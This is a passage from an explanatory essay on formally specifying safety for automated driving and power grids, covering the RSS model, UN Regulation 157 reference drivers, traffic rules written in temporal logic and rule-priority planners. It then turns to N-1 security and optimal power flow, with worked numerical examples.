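The Pennsylvania group also looked at the promise in the name, that a car which follows the rules is never responsible for an accident. This is true by definition, because a car counts as responsible only if it broke the rules, so it gives no information about how many accidents happen. It would be more informative to know whether every accident has at least one responsible party, since otherwise two cars could collide while both follow the rules. The group left this question open, along with four problems about whether the rules are safe, whether cars can follow them, and whether both still hold under small measurement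 errors. None of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could even express the problems.

Later work closed part of the gap with a tool that needs more human guidance. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The study proves that the rule for cars in the same lane prevents collisions, and gives a way to turn the proved model into program code without losing the guarantee. The proof still takes the braking rates as given.

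### Friction, slopes and unknown brakes

The most detailed criticism concerns whether those rates can be known. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) goes through the physics behind each term. Weast worked for Intel, which ran the RSS test fleet with Mobileye and paid for the research.

Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, and downhill slopes and bends leave less of that grip for slowing the car. Suppose the tyres limit braking on a level road to 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car. On a 10% downhill slope, these limits fall to about 3 and 7, and the required gap in the example grows from 62.6 to 81 metres. In a bend, the tyres must also push the car sideways. If they can provide 5 metres per second squared in total and the bend requires 3, only 4 remain for braking, because the two forces act at right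 angles (3² + 4² = 5²).

The car does not have exact values for most of these quantities. It cannot detect whether the driver ahead has fitted better brakes or tyres, and its own brakes may be worn, hot or wet. Two cars on the same snowy road can also have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. This case corresponds to the last row of the table and requires a longer gap than a road that is slippery for both cars.

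For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second, the calculated safe gap is about 40 metres when both brake well. It rises to 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A car that always kept a 727-metre gap would be safe, but other drivers would constantly pull into the space.

The study also found that the formula can give too short a distance. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car, so that the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the gap can be smallest before then. In the earlier example, but with rear braking of 8 and front braking of 4, as for a sports car behind a heavy lorry, the formula gives 4.6 metres. But the car gains 3.5 metres on the lorry during the response time and another 6.1 before its speed drops to the lorry's, so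 it needs 9.6 metres. At 4.6 metres, it hits the lorry while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for these cases.

Defenders of RSS respond to the point about friction by varying the parameter values with road conditions. The original paper already allowed for separate values on wet, icy or snowy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) presents the parameters as a way to adjust the balance between safety and usefulness to local expectations. But a car needs information about ice to use its ice values. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "hill with possible ice", and proving the distance safe for the worst case in each. The car then selects a region based on the evidence it has. In near-freezing temperatures, for example, it would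 switch to cautious values before a bridge even if its sensors had not detected ice.

As they acknowledge, the uncertainty remains, but it moves from the formula to the choice of region, where engineers can at least estimate how often the car chooses wrongly. The proof then holds within each region, and the remaining risk is that the car has selected the wrong one.

### Agreeing on the kinds of assumption

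The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do. These include how hard the car ahead may brake, how fast a vehicle alongside may move sideways and how long another driver takes to respond. The standard does not set numerical values for these assumptions.

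Two developers can therefore both comply while building cars that behave differently. If one assumes that cars ahead brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and the other assumes 6, the first developer's car needs a gap of 62.6 metres in the example and the second's needs 54.3. The standard lets a regulator see this difference and ask each developer to justify its number, but it doesn't establish which number is right.

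### Reference drivers

Under UN Regulation 157, the criterion is whether a good human driver would have avoided a collision, rather than who would be to blame for it. An annex to the regulation, published by UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, uses a simulated "competent and careful" driver to divide critical situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. The automated system has to avoid the preventable collisions. The annex offers two mathematical models of such a reference driver as guidance for approval authorities. Both models can brake but not steer.

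In performance model 1, the model driver reacts when set thresholds are crossed. When another car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared.

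Performance model 2, the fuzzy safety model, brakes in anticipation of danger. "Fuzzy" means that it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of switching between safe and unsafe. It first checks whether the other car will enter the path of its own car before its own car has gone past. If so, it calculates two scores. The proactive score measures whether its own car could still stop if the other car braked hard, using distances calculated much like those in the RSS formula but without the acceleration during the response time. The critical score measures whether a collision is close at the current speeds. A proactive score of 1 leads to comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared, and a critical score can raise this to 6. The model starts to brake 0.75 seconds after it detects the risk.

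### The same cut-in under three standards

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second. A car in the next lane, travelling at 15 metres per second, is 24 metres ahead when it starts moving sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 metre per second. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the centre of lanes 3.5 metres wide, so their sides are 1.7 metres apart. The gap ahead shrinks by 10 metres every second until the automated car brakes.

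Model 1 detects the movement after 0.375 seconds and starts braking after 1.525 seconds, when 8.75 metres remain, but it needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed. Model 2 detects a risk immediately, because 24 metres is far below the distance of about 57 metres at which its proactive score reaches 1. It starts braking after 0.75 seconds.

RSS also needs sideways values, for example a sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 metres per second squared and sideways braking of at least 0.8 metres per second squared. The safe distance between the sides of the cars is then about 2.1 metres, so the situation is dangerous as soon as the other car starts to move across. The proper response is mainly up to that car, which has to stop moving sideways. If it has not begun braking sideways after the 1-second response time, the automated car has to avoid the collision if it can. With 14 metres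 left, it can do this by braking at 4 metres per second squared.

| Standard | Braking starts (s) | Strongest braking (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance model 1 | 1.5 | 7.6 | Hits the other car at 3.3 m/s |
| Performance model 2 | 0.75 | 4 | Stays 2.4 m clear |
| RSS | 1.0 | 4 | Stays 1.5 m clear |

Model 1 is the only one to crash because it starts braking later, even though it brakes almost twice as hard as the others. The collision counts as unpreventable under model 1, so an automated system that also crashed here could still pass, but it would fail under model 2.

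The regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds. Braking this way removes a speed difference of 10 metres per second within 11.8 metres. The regulation measures the gap when the other car's wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and in this example the gap is then about 12.5 metres. Because this is more than 11.8 metres, the rule requires the system to avoid a collision that the regulation's model 1 does not avoid.

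### How well the models match real drivers

Tests on real near-crashes gave similar results. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In each case another car had cut in and the driver had braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model drive instead. Model 1 generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. Model 2 braked much earlier than the human drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

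Three crashes alone do not show that model 1 is worse than a careful driver, because all 38 drivers in the sample had avoided a crash. The sample therefore leaves out any who reacted too late, and a model of average skill would be expected to crash in a few of these cases. The late braking is stronger evidence, since it appeared across the sample. Olleja and colleagues also note that the regulation gives no source for model 1's values, although a document from the Japanese car industry gives some background. They conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

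The choice of reference driver decides whether the automated car is judged at fault in many collisions. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated 408 collisions between an automated car and another vehicle, then replayed each one with a reference driver controlling the automated car's speed. The fuzzy model failed to avoid 11.3% of the collisions, a Japanese careful-driver model of the same type as model 1 failed to avoid 20.3%, and RSS failed to avoid 2.9%. All three avoided 73.8%, and none avoided 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, the verdict depends on which reference driver the tester picks.

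These percentages describe collisions that a program created to be difficult but avoidable, so they do not show how often the models would disagree about accidents on real roads. The models also cannot steer, so, as Xiao and colleagues note, a collision that the fuzzy model cannot avoid by braking might still have been avoidable by swerving.

### What the law asks for

The law states the target in words and leaves the calculations to annexes, guidance and expert judgement. Where Regulation 157 has no specific rule, the system must reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the copy on Lexploria. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) quotes a broader aim from the UN forum behind the regulation, that automated vehicles should not cause injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable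 and preventable". Of the two methods described above, RSS and IEEE 2846 deal with what a car must foresee, and reference drivers with what it could have prevented.

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems extends the comparison with a competent and careful driver from lane keeping to driverless vehicles in general. It relies less on fixed formulas and more on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the manufacturer prepares and the authorities examine. It is not yet in force because countries can object until the end of January 2027.

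Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes its standard from existing criminal law, under which driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's driving after the event, while the Act applies it to a type of vehicle before it goes on the road. The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer overall. The secretary uses the statement when deciding whether a vehicle counts as self-driving. The Department for Transport began collecting evidence on what the statement should contain in June 2025, and the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

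The Act does not specify whether a vehicle has to match a careful driver on average or in every situation. A fleet might injure half as many people per mile as careful drivers do, but occasionally hit a stopped lorry that any of them would have seen. A statement of safety principles based only on injury rates would allow this fleet. But the fleet would fail a test with a reference driver, which treats each of those collisions as preventable, so a statement based only on reference drivers could keep it off the road even though it would prevent injuries.

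## Turning traffic law into logic

Reference drivers and safe-distance formulas cover possible collisions, but an automated car also has to obey the traffic code in ordinary driving. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated nine German motorway rules into temporal logic. They argue that traffic rules are vague partly because courts have to reach verdicts with little evidence. An automated car records the traffic around it, so more exact rules can be applied.

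The method has four steps. The first is to collect the relevant laws, court decisions and advice from lawyers. The second is to rewrite each rule in exact but ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. The third is to define the terms, and the fourth is to combine them into a formula.

### The following-distance rule

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many national codes are based, has a similar provision.

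In the plain-language version, the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the car has a fixed time from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance.

The formula needs four predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment.

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Same lane | Both vehicles are at least partly in the same lane |
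| In front | The other vehicle's rear is ahead of the car's front |
| Cut in | The other vehicle is in more than one lane, including the car's, and points towards the car's lane |
| Safe distance | The gap is longer than a braking formula requires |

The braking formula resembles the one in RSS but assumes that the car does not accelerate before it brakes. With the time limit set to three seconds, the whole rule is:

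G (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut in ∧ P ¬cut in) → safe distance)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". O ("once") means that something was true at some moment in the last three seconds, and P ("previously") means that it was true one time step earlier. A cut-in has just started if it is happening now but was not happening one step earlier. So the car must at all times keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds.

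Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and one cuts in 8 metres ahead of the other. With the study's values, the required gap is about 11.1 metres. If the rear car brakes at 1 metre per second squared, after one second its speed is 29 metres per second and the gap has grown to 8.5 metres. The required gap has dropped to 7.9 metres, so the car has restored a safe distance with two seconds to spare.

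### Choices the law did not make

The law gives no braking rates or reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, that the vehicle ahead can brake at 10.5, and that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the required gap is then 7 metres, compared with 62.6 metres in the previous section's RSS example. Both formulas are interpretations of "far enough to stop", and the difference comes almost entirely from the assumed values.

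The engineers also had to decide when a vehicle is in a lane. Under their definition, a lorry with one wheel over the marking is in two lanes, so cars behind it in either lane must keep their distance.

The three seconds are another choice. The plain-language version requires the car to recover the gap, but the formula only suspends the duty for three seconds. A car could accelerate towards the vehicle that cut in and still comply, provided the gap was safe again when the time ran out. The exemption applies only when the other vehicle cuts in, so a car that moves into a short gap itself has to comply immediately.

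Other rules needed similar decisions. Drivers on German motorways generally may not pass on the right, but they may in congestion if they are only slightly faster. The study defines congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in a lane moving at no more than 10 km/h, and "slightly faster" as a difference of less than 20 km/h. It lists all these values as user-defined parameters, so another team could change them and get different verdicts from the same formulas.

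### How human drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| No unnecessary hard braking | 94.93% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No obstruction of traffic flow | 99.79% |
| No illegal passing on the right | 99.17% |
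| All tested rules together | 36.56% |

Rules on stopping, turning round and leaving room for emergency vehicles scored 100%, but the recordings contained no situations that would have tested them. The researchers left out a rule about traffic joining the motorway because the recorded stretches had no access ramps.

If no vehicle had broken more than one rule, 34.7% would have complied with all of them. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so few vehicles both followed too closely and went too fast.

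The safe-distance result probably overstates how well the drivers complied. The 0.3-second reaction time suits a computer. At 20 metres per second, a person who needs a full second to react would require 21 metres instead of 7. A longer recording would also give each driver more chances to break the rule.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) likewise found more and larger violations of the safe-distance rule than of the speed limit. It concludes that automated vehicles need knowledge of human behaviour as well as fixed rules to drive flexibly. Maierhofer and colleagues are more optimistic about strict compliance, arguing that a car that reacts quickly can follow the rules without disrupting traffic. That is plausible with a 7-metre gap, but with a 62.6-metre gap other drivers would often move into the space, and each cut-in would start another three-second exemption.

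### Exceptions

Drivers sometimes have to do what a rule normally forbids. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke distinguish violations, in which a driver breaks a rule that applies, from exceptions, in which the rule does not apply or another rule overrides it.

Their main example is a red light. The basic formula requires a car at a red light to stand still within a metre of the stop line. To let emergency vehicles through, they add an alternative:

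G (at intersection ∧ red light → (at stop line ∧ stopped) ∨ (emergency vehicle behind ∧ crosses stop line))

The symbol ∨ means "or". Manas and Paschke tested the formula on a simulated scene in which a car crosses the line to make way, and the scene satisfied it. They then edited the scene so that the car stayed where it was and the emergency vehicle hit it, which they counted as a violation. But the edited scene also satisfies the formula as written, because a car that stays at the line satisfies the part before "or". The formula permits the car to make way but does not require it to. Another rule would be needed to require this, and it would also have to cover crossing traffic and whether the siren or blue light is on. Manas and Paschke left out the light and siren for brevity.

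They also tested the reverse case, in which a car has a green light but must stop for a pedestrian on the crossing. In both tests, they assumed that the car had recognised the exceptional situation correctly. A rule check took about 2.7 seconds on average, which they think may be too slow for continuous use on the road. They suggest checking exceptions only when something like an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

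Traffic rules also need exceptions for obstructions, and each exception adds terms to define. If a car may cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, someone has to decide whether a delivery van that stopped ten seconds ago counts as an obstruction.

### Other countries, and the sea

The same manoeuvre can be legal in one country and illegal in another. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if it is safe, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. German law has no such exception, so a formula written for one country would give wrong results in the other. Manas and Paschke argue that written rules handle such differences better than learned driving software, because engineers can edit a formula for a new country, while a neural network needs expensive retraining. They also distinguish explicit rules, found in laws and on signs, from implicit ones,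 which drivers pick up through experience and local custom and which have no legal text to translate into logic.

Ships on the high seas all follow one set of international collision regulations, but parts of it are harder to translate into logic than a motorway code. Some rules are already numerical, such as the one that counts a vessel as overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam, the line straight out from its side. Others require a crew to act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". The German following rule depends on whether the driver can stop, which engineers can calculate once they have chosen braking rates. Good seamanship means what experienced sailors would do, so there is no equivalent calculation. Krasowski and Althoff formalised the rules for encounters between two power-driven vessels in 2021, using adjustable parameters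 whose values somebody still has to choose.

### When rules conflict

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a scooter rider who fell from a bike lane onto the road in front of a Waymo car. The car could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider, so it swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A planner, the software that chooses the car's path, would have found no acceptable path if it had to satisfy every rule at once.

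Engineers could write an exception for every conflict in advance, but twelve rules have 4,083 possible combinations of two or more. A more common solution is to give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations. Suppose each metre of missing clearance adds 10 points and each second over a solid line adds 1. The car would then pass a cyclist half a metre too close (5 points) to avoid spending six seconds over the line (6 points). Raising the weight on clearance fixes this case but can lead to bad choices in others.

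A rule hierarchy ranks traffic rules by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known version, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives a path a score of zero if the path complies and a higher score the worse the violation. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on a higher-priority rule.

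The way a rule scores violations matters because the car may have to break it. If a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

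A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules, so a regulator can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Regions could also extend a shared rulebook with local rules, such as which side to drive on. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom, or ranking two unranked rules, never reverses an existing preference, though adding a rule higher up can. An incomplete ranking may leave two paths with no order between them, although the car has to choose one. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this by sorting all the rules into ranked classes, so that any two paths are comparable.

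Formal versions of traffic law are still partial. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, while Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules, because encoding a whole traffic code is laborious.

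Some rankings amount to moral decisions. In one nuTonomy experiment, two virtual vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, both coming towards it. One was in the car's lane, driving against traffic, and the other was in the oncoming lane. The car could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so a crash was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the other vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set priorities on safety and liability after public debate.

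### A cyclist and a solid line

If every rule has its own rank, paths are compared in the same way that words are put in alphabetical order. The path that violates the highest-priority rule least comes first, and lower rules matter only when paths tie on all the rules above them. Choosing the first path in this order is called lexicographic minimum violation.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The car can stay in its lane and pass with 0.9 metres between them, or cross the line and pass with 1.5 metres.

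| Rule, highest priority first | Violation if it stays in lane | Violation if it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 1.5 m from cyclists | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line | 0 | 4 s |
| Do not lose time | 1 s | 2 s |

The car crosses the line because that path does better on the top rule. The time it spends over the line, whether four seconds or forty, doesn't change the result. Swapping the first two rules would make the car squeeze past without crossing the line.

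The ranking is strict, so the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the car can stay behind the cyclist and loses 40 seconds by doing so, that path scores 0, 0 and 40 and beats both others. The car would therefore follow the cyclist for as long as the line stayed solid. Ranking lost time above the solid line would let the car overtake, but it would then also cross solid lines to save a single second.

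### A planner with twelve ranked rules

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing the size of each violation into steps. Differences within a step count as ties, which lower rules can break. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same, while 10 km/h would be worse. In the cyclist example, if all delays under ten seconds fell into the same step, the car would no longer cross the line to save one second. But someone has to choose the boundaries between steps, and a tiny difference across a boundary still overrides every lower rule.

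Steps also let the planner combine all the rules into one number. In an example with a broken-down car, the rules in order of priority are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. Collision violations have the values 0 or 1, progress violations 0 to 6, and lane violations 0 to 3. The total is:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

A path that leaves the lane, passes the car and returns has violations of 0 for collision, 1 for progress and 1 for lane keeping, for a score of 5. A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress has violations of 0, 5 and 0, and scores 20. A path that hits the car has violations of 1, 4 and 0, and scores 48. The multipliers preserve the ranking because the largest possible progress and lane violations together add 27 to the score, less than the 32 added by a single collision.

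The full planner has twelve ranked rules in signal temporal logic. Avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances rank near the top, and keeping to the schedule is last. The list includes the safe-distance rule, but its exemption for cut-ins now lasts two seconds instead of three.

Halder and colleagues also had to change the usual margin, which records only the worst instant. Once a car has left its lane, a path that returns promptly can have the same margin as one that stays outside, so the planner cannot use it to choose between them. Their replacement also measures how long the violation lasts.

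Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a path, compared with 4.9 seconds for the standard method of optimising one rule after another. The standard method also failed to find any path in 51.3% of scenarios. The new planner samples a limited number of paths, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one. In a simulated intersection test, the car chose a new path every 0.2 seconds, so an average of 0.38 seconds would be too slow on a real road. They also recommend that a remote operator or an automatic checker approve any path that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car would carry out an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

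### Whether people agree with the ranking

Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules, ranked them and compared the ranked rules with a public dataset of the paths people prefer. They found that the rules and their ranking fit well with human judgements of driving.

*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) reports a small survey in which people chose between two paths. The paper ranks paths by score first, then by how close they end to their target, then by length. This ranking matched 124 of 146 votes (84.9%), compared with 72.9% for the score alone. But score and closeness to the target never favoured different paths in the survey, so the votes cannot show whether people agree with putting score first.

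Agreement on ordinary choices is also weak evidence about the hardest ones, such as whether fault should outrank the severity of a crash. How a rule measures violations can change the result even when the ranking of rules stays the same. Chang and colleagues score insufficient clearance to other vehicles by its worst moment, but they also tried adding up the shortfalls along the path. The worst-moment score rates a path that is slightly too close for a long time better than one that is briefly much too close, and using the total can reverse that order.

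### A verdict for each possible action

The motorway formulas can be used to check a path once it has been recorded or planned. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that includes the car's possible next actions in the specification. Its rules are written in terms of zones, the stretches of road that a vehicle occupies or could reach within a given time. The software predicts the outcome of each action open to the car and gives a separate verdict for each.

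In one example of MakSafe's use, a car travelling at 5 metres per second is approaching a point where its lane splits in two. The rule requires it to stay more than two seconds from a collision. The vehicle in the left lane is travelling at the same speed, so the gap stays constant. The vehicle in the right lane is 5.5 metres ahead and travelling at 2 metres per second, so the car would reach it in about 1.8 seconds. MakSafe therefore classifies the left lane as safe and the right lane as unsafe. If the car slows to 2 metres per second, it no longer reaches the split within two seconds, so there is no violation.

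Many earlier tools check a rule only at regular time steps. MakSafe instead calculates the relevant moments, such as when a vehicle enters a lane or when two vehicles are closest. In tests with up to 50 surrounding vehicles, a check took between 23 and 61 millionths of a second, which is fast enough for the car to compare many actions before choosing one.

The forecasts assume that surrounding vehicles keep a constant acceleration. In the example, the left lane is safe only if the vehicle there does not brake suddenly, but the German following rule requires drivers to allow for sudden braking. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that their verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast. They have not yet modelled curved roads or proved by machine that the software computes the zones as defined.

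## Defining safe operation of a power grid

Unlike most traffic rules, which apply to one vehicle at a time, a definition of safe operation for a power grid has to cover the whole network, because the flow on each line depends on every generator and customer. Engineers build this definition in layers. The first few cover the grid as it is now, and the later ones cover what would happen if something failed.

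### Limits on the present state

Power lines store almost no energy, so at every moment

generation = demand + losses

where the losses are the power that turns into heat in the lines. A similar balance applies at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The power produced at a bus minus the power used there equals the power that leaves along the lines. Each bus has one such equation for active power and another for reactive power.

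The next layer is the line ratings. A line that carries active power P and reactive power Q, and has a rating of S, must satisfy

√(P² + Q²) ≤ S

The voltage V at every bus must also stay within a band:

V_min ≤ V ≤ V_max

Engineers usually state voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a system in which a language model runs studies of proposed connections to the grid. The system's voltage limits are 0.95 to 1.05 in normal conditions and 0.90 to 1.10 after a failure. On a 400-kilovolt network, these limits are 380 to 420 kilovolts and 360 to 440 kilovolts.

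Finally, the frequency f must stay close to its nominal value f₀:

|f − f₀| ≤ Δf

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets conditions on voltage, power flows and frequency that a grid must meet to be in its "normal state". It also contains an environment assumption about frequency. Operators plan their fastest reserves around a "reference incident", the largest sudden gap between generation and demand that they prepare for. After a gap of that size or smaller, the frequency should settle within a set distance of its nominal value, then return to a narrower range within a set time. If power stations fail and the loss exceeds the reference incident, these targets no longer apply, just as the train's stopping distance no longer applied on wet leaves.

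### Surviving the loss of one component

Two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 70 megawatts each from a power station to a city. Reactive power is negligible, and the grid is within all its limits. If one line fails, its power moves to the other, which then carries 140 megawatts, 40% above its rating.

The N-1 criterion rules out the starting state. It considers a list of contingencies, which are failures that the operator plans for, and requires that

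for every contingency c on the list: all limits hold after c

To comply, the two lines can carry only 100 megawatts in total, so half of their combined capacity stays unused. Three such lines could carry 200 megawatts, leaving a third of their capacity unused. Many operators accept a higher load for a short time after a failure. *Grid-Mind*, for example, allows 110% of a line's emergency rating at this stage.

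The European version accounts for what operators can do after the failure. Suppose the remaining line can carry 140 megawatts for 15 minutes without damage, and a generator in the city can supply 40 megawatts within 10 minutes. The grid is then in the normal state with 70 megawatts on each line. If that generator is out for repair, the same flows put the grid in the "alert state", in which the grid is within every limit but a listed contingency would break one and the available remedies would not be enough. Once the grid breaks a limit, it is in the "emergency state".

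The result also depends on which contingencies the operator lists. European Union rules call the loss of one line or one generator an "ordinary" contingency, and the simultaneous loss of several components from a common cause an "exceptional" one. If both lines in the example hang from the same towers, a landslide could bring down both, but an operator who lists only ordinary contingencies would never test this case.

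A safety specification must also cover how to treat a grid that already fails the test. By default, *Grid-Mind* rejects a new power plant only if the plant causes a new failure. If losing a certain line already overloads another, a plant that makes the overload worse can still pass. An optional setting also rejects plants that worsen an existing failure by more than a set amount.

### The seconds after a fault

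An N-1 check usually compares two steady states, one before the failure and one after the grid has settled. But the grid may never reach the second state, because a short circuit that outlasts the critical clearing time throws generators out of step. The protection equipment therefore has to isolate every fault in time:

t_clear < t_critical

This protects what the European Union rules call rotor angle stability, the ability of generators to stay synchronized with each other. The rules also require operators to consider whether frequency and voltage remain stable after a disturbance.

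For most grids no simple formula gives the critical clearing time, so engineers simulate faults. *Grid-Mind* simulates a short circuit lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and follows the grid for ten seconds. The grid passes if the simulation runs to the end and no generator finishes more than one full turn ahead of another. For plants that use inverters, an optional test requires the grid's short-circuit strength at the connection point to be at least three times the plant's size. Shamseldein describes this as a screening test that the utility's own study should replace before final approval.

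### The cheapest plan within the limits

Many combinations of generator outputs can satisfy the limits, and operators want the cheapest. Finding it is called the optimal power flow problem. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) uses a version in which running a generator at output P costs aP² + bP + c, with different constants for each generator. The solver minimises the total cost while keeping power balanced at every bus and staying within the limits on generators, lines and voltages.

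Suppose the city in the example needs 140 megawatts. The distant power station produces electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour, and the generator in the city for $50. If we ignore losses, the cheapest plan takes all the power from the distant station and costs $2,800 an hour. But this plan puts 70 megawatts on each line, so it fails the N-1 criterion.

Security-constrained optimal power flow adds the criterion to the problem. If the limits must hold immediately after a line fails, the distant station can send only 100 megawatts and the city's generator has to supply the other 40, which raises the cost to $4,000 an hour. If operators may start the city's generator after the failure, the original plan is acceptable and the extra cost arises only if a line fails. However, this relies on the generator starting in time.

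### Why operators cannot check everything

The equations for alternating current are nonlinear, which makes them slow to solve on large networks, though less so than they used to be. Johnson and Shin report that an optimal power flow problem with 78,484 buses takes about 390 seconds on an ordinary processor and about 16 seconds on a graphics processor.

That time is for one moment with no contingencies. The security-constrained problem adds another copy of the network equations for each contingency. If a grid has 10,000 components and each check takes a tenth of a second, checking a finished plan against every single failure takes about 17 minutes on one processor, and demand will have changed by then. Checking it against all of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of failures would take 58 days. Simulating the seconds after a fault takes longer still, and the result depends on where the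 fault occurs and how long it lasts. Deciding which power stations to switch on adds yes-or-no choices to the nonlinear equations, and Johnson and Shin describe that combined problem as still open.

Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, and *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering, approximation and decomposition among them. Filtering uses a quick estimate to discard contingencies that look harmless. Decomposition splits the problem into smaller ones, for instance by first solving it without contingencies and then adding only those the solution would not withstand.

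A common quick estimate uses a fixed factor for each pair of lines, which gives the share of a failed line's power that moves to another line:

new flow = old flow + factor × flow on the failed line

For the two parallel lines, the factor is 1, so the new flow is 70 + 1 × 70 = 140 megawatts. The estimate takes one multiplication and one addition, but it covers only active power, so a filter based on it could discard a failure that causes voltage collapse without overloading any line.

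### What the DC approximation leaves out

That estimate comes from the "DC" approximation, which most electricity markets also use to choose generator outputs. It is called "DC" because its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit, although the grid carries alternating current.

If resistance is ignored, the active power on a line is

P = V₁V₂ sin θ / X

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends. The angle θ measures how far the alternating voltage at one end is ahead of the other in its cycle, and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to changes in current. The DC approximation sets both voltages to 1.0 and replaces sin θ with θ, measured in radians:

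P = θ / X

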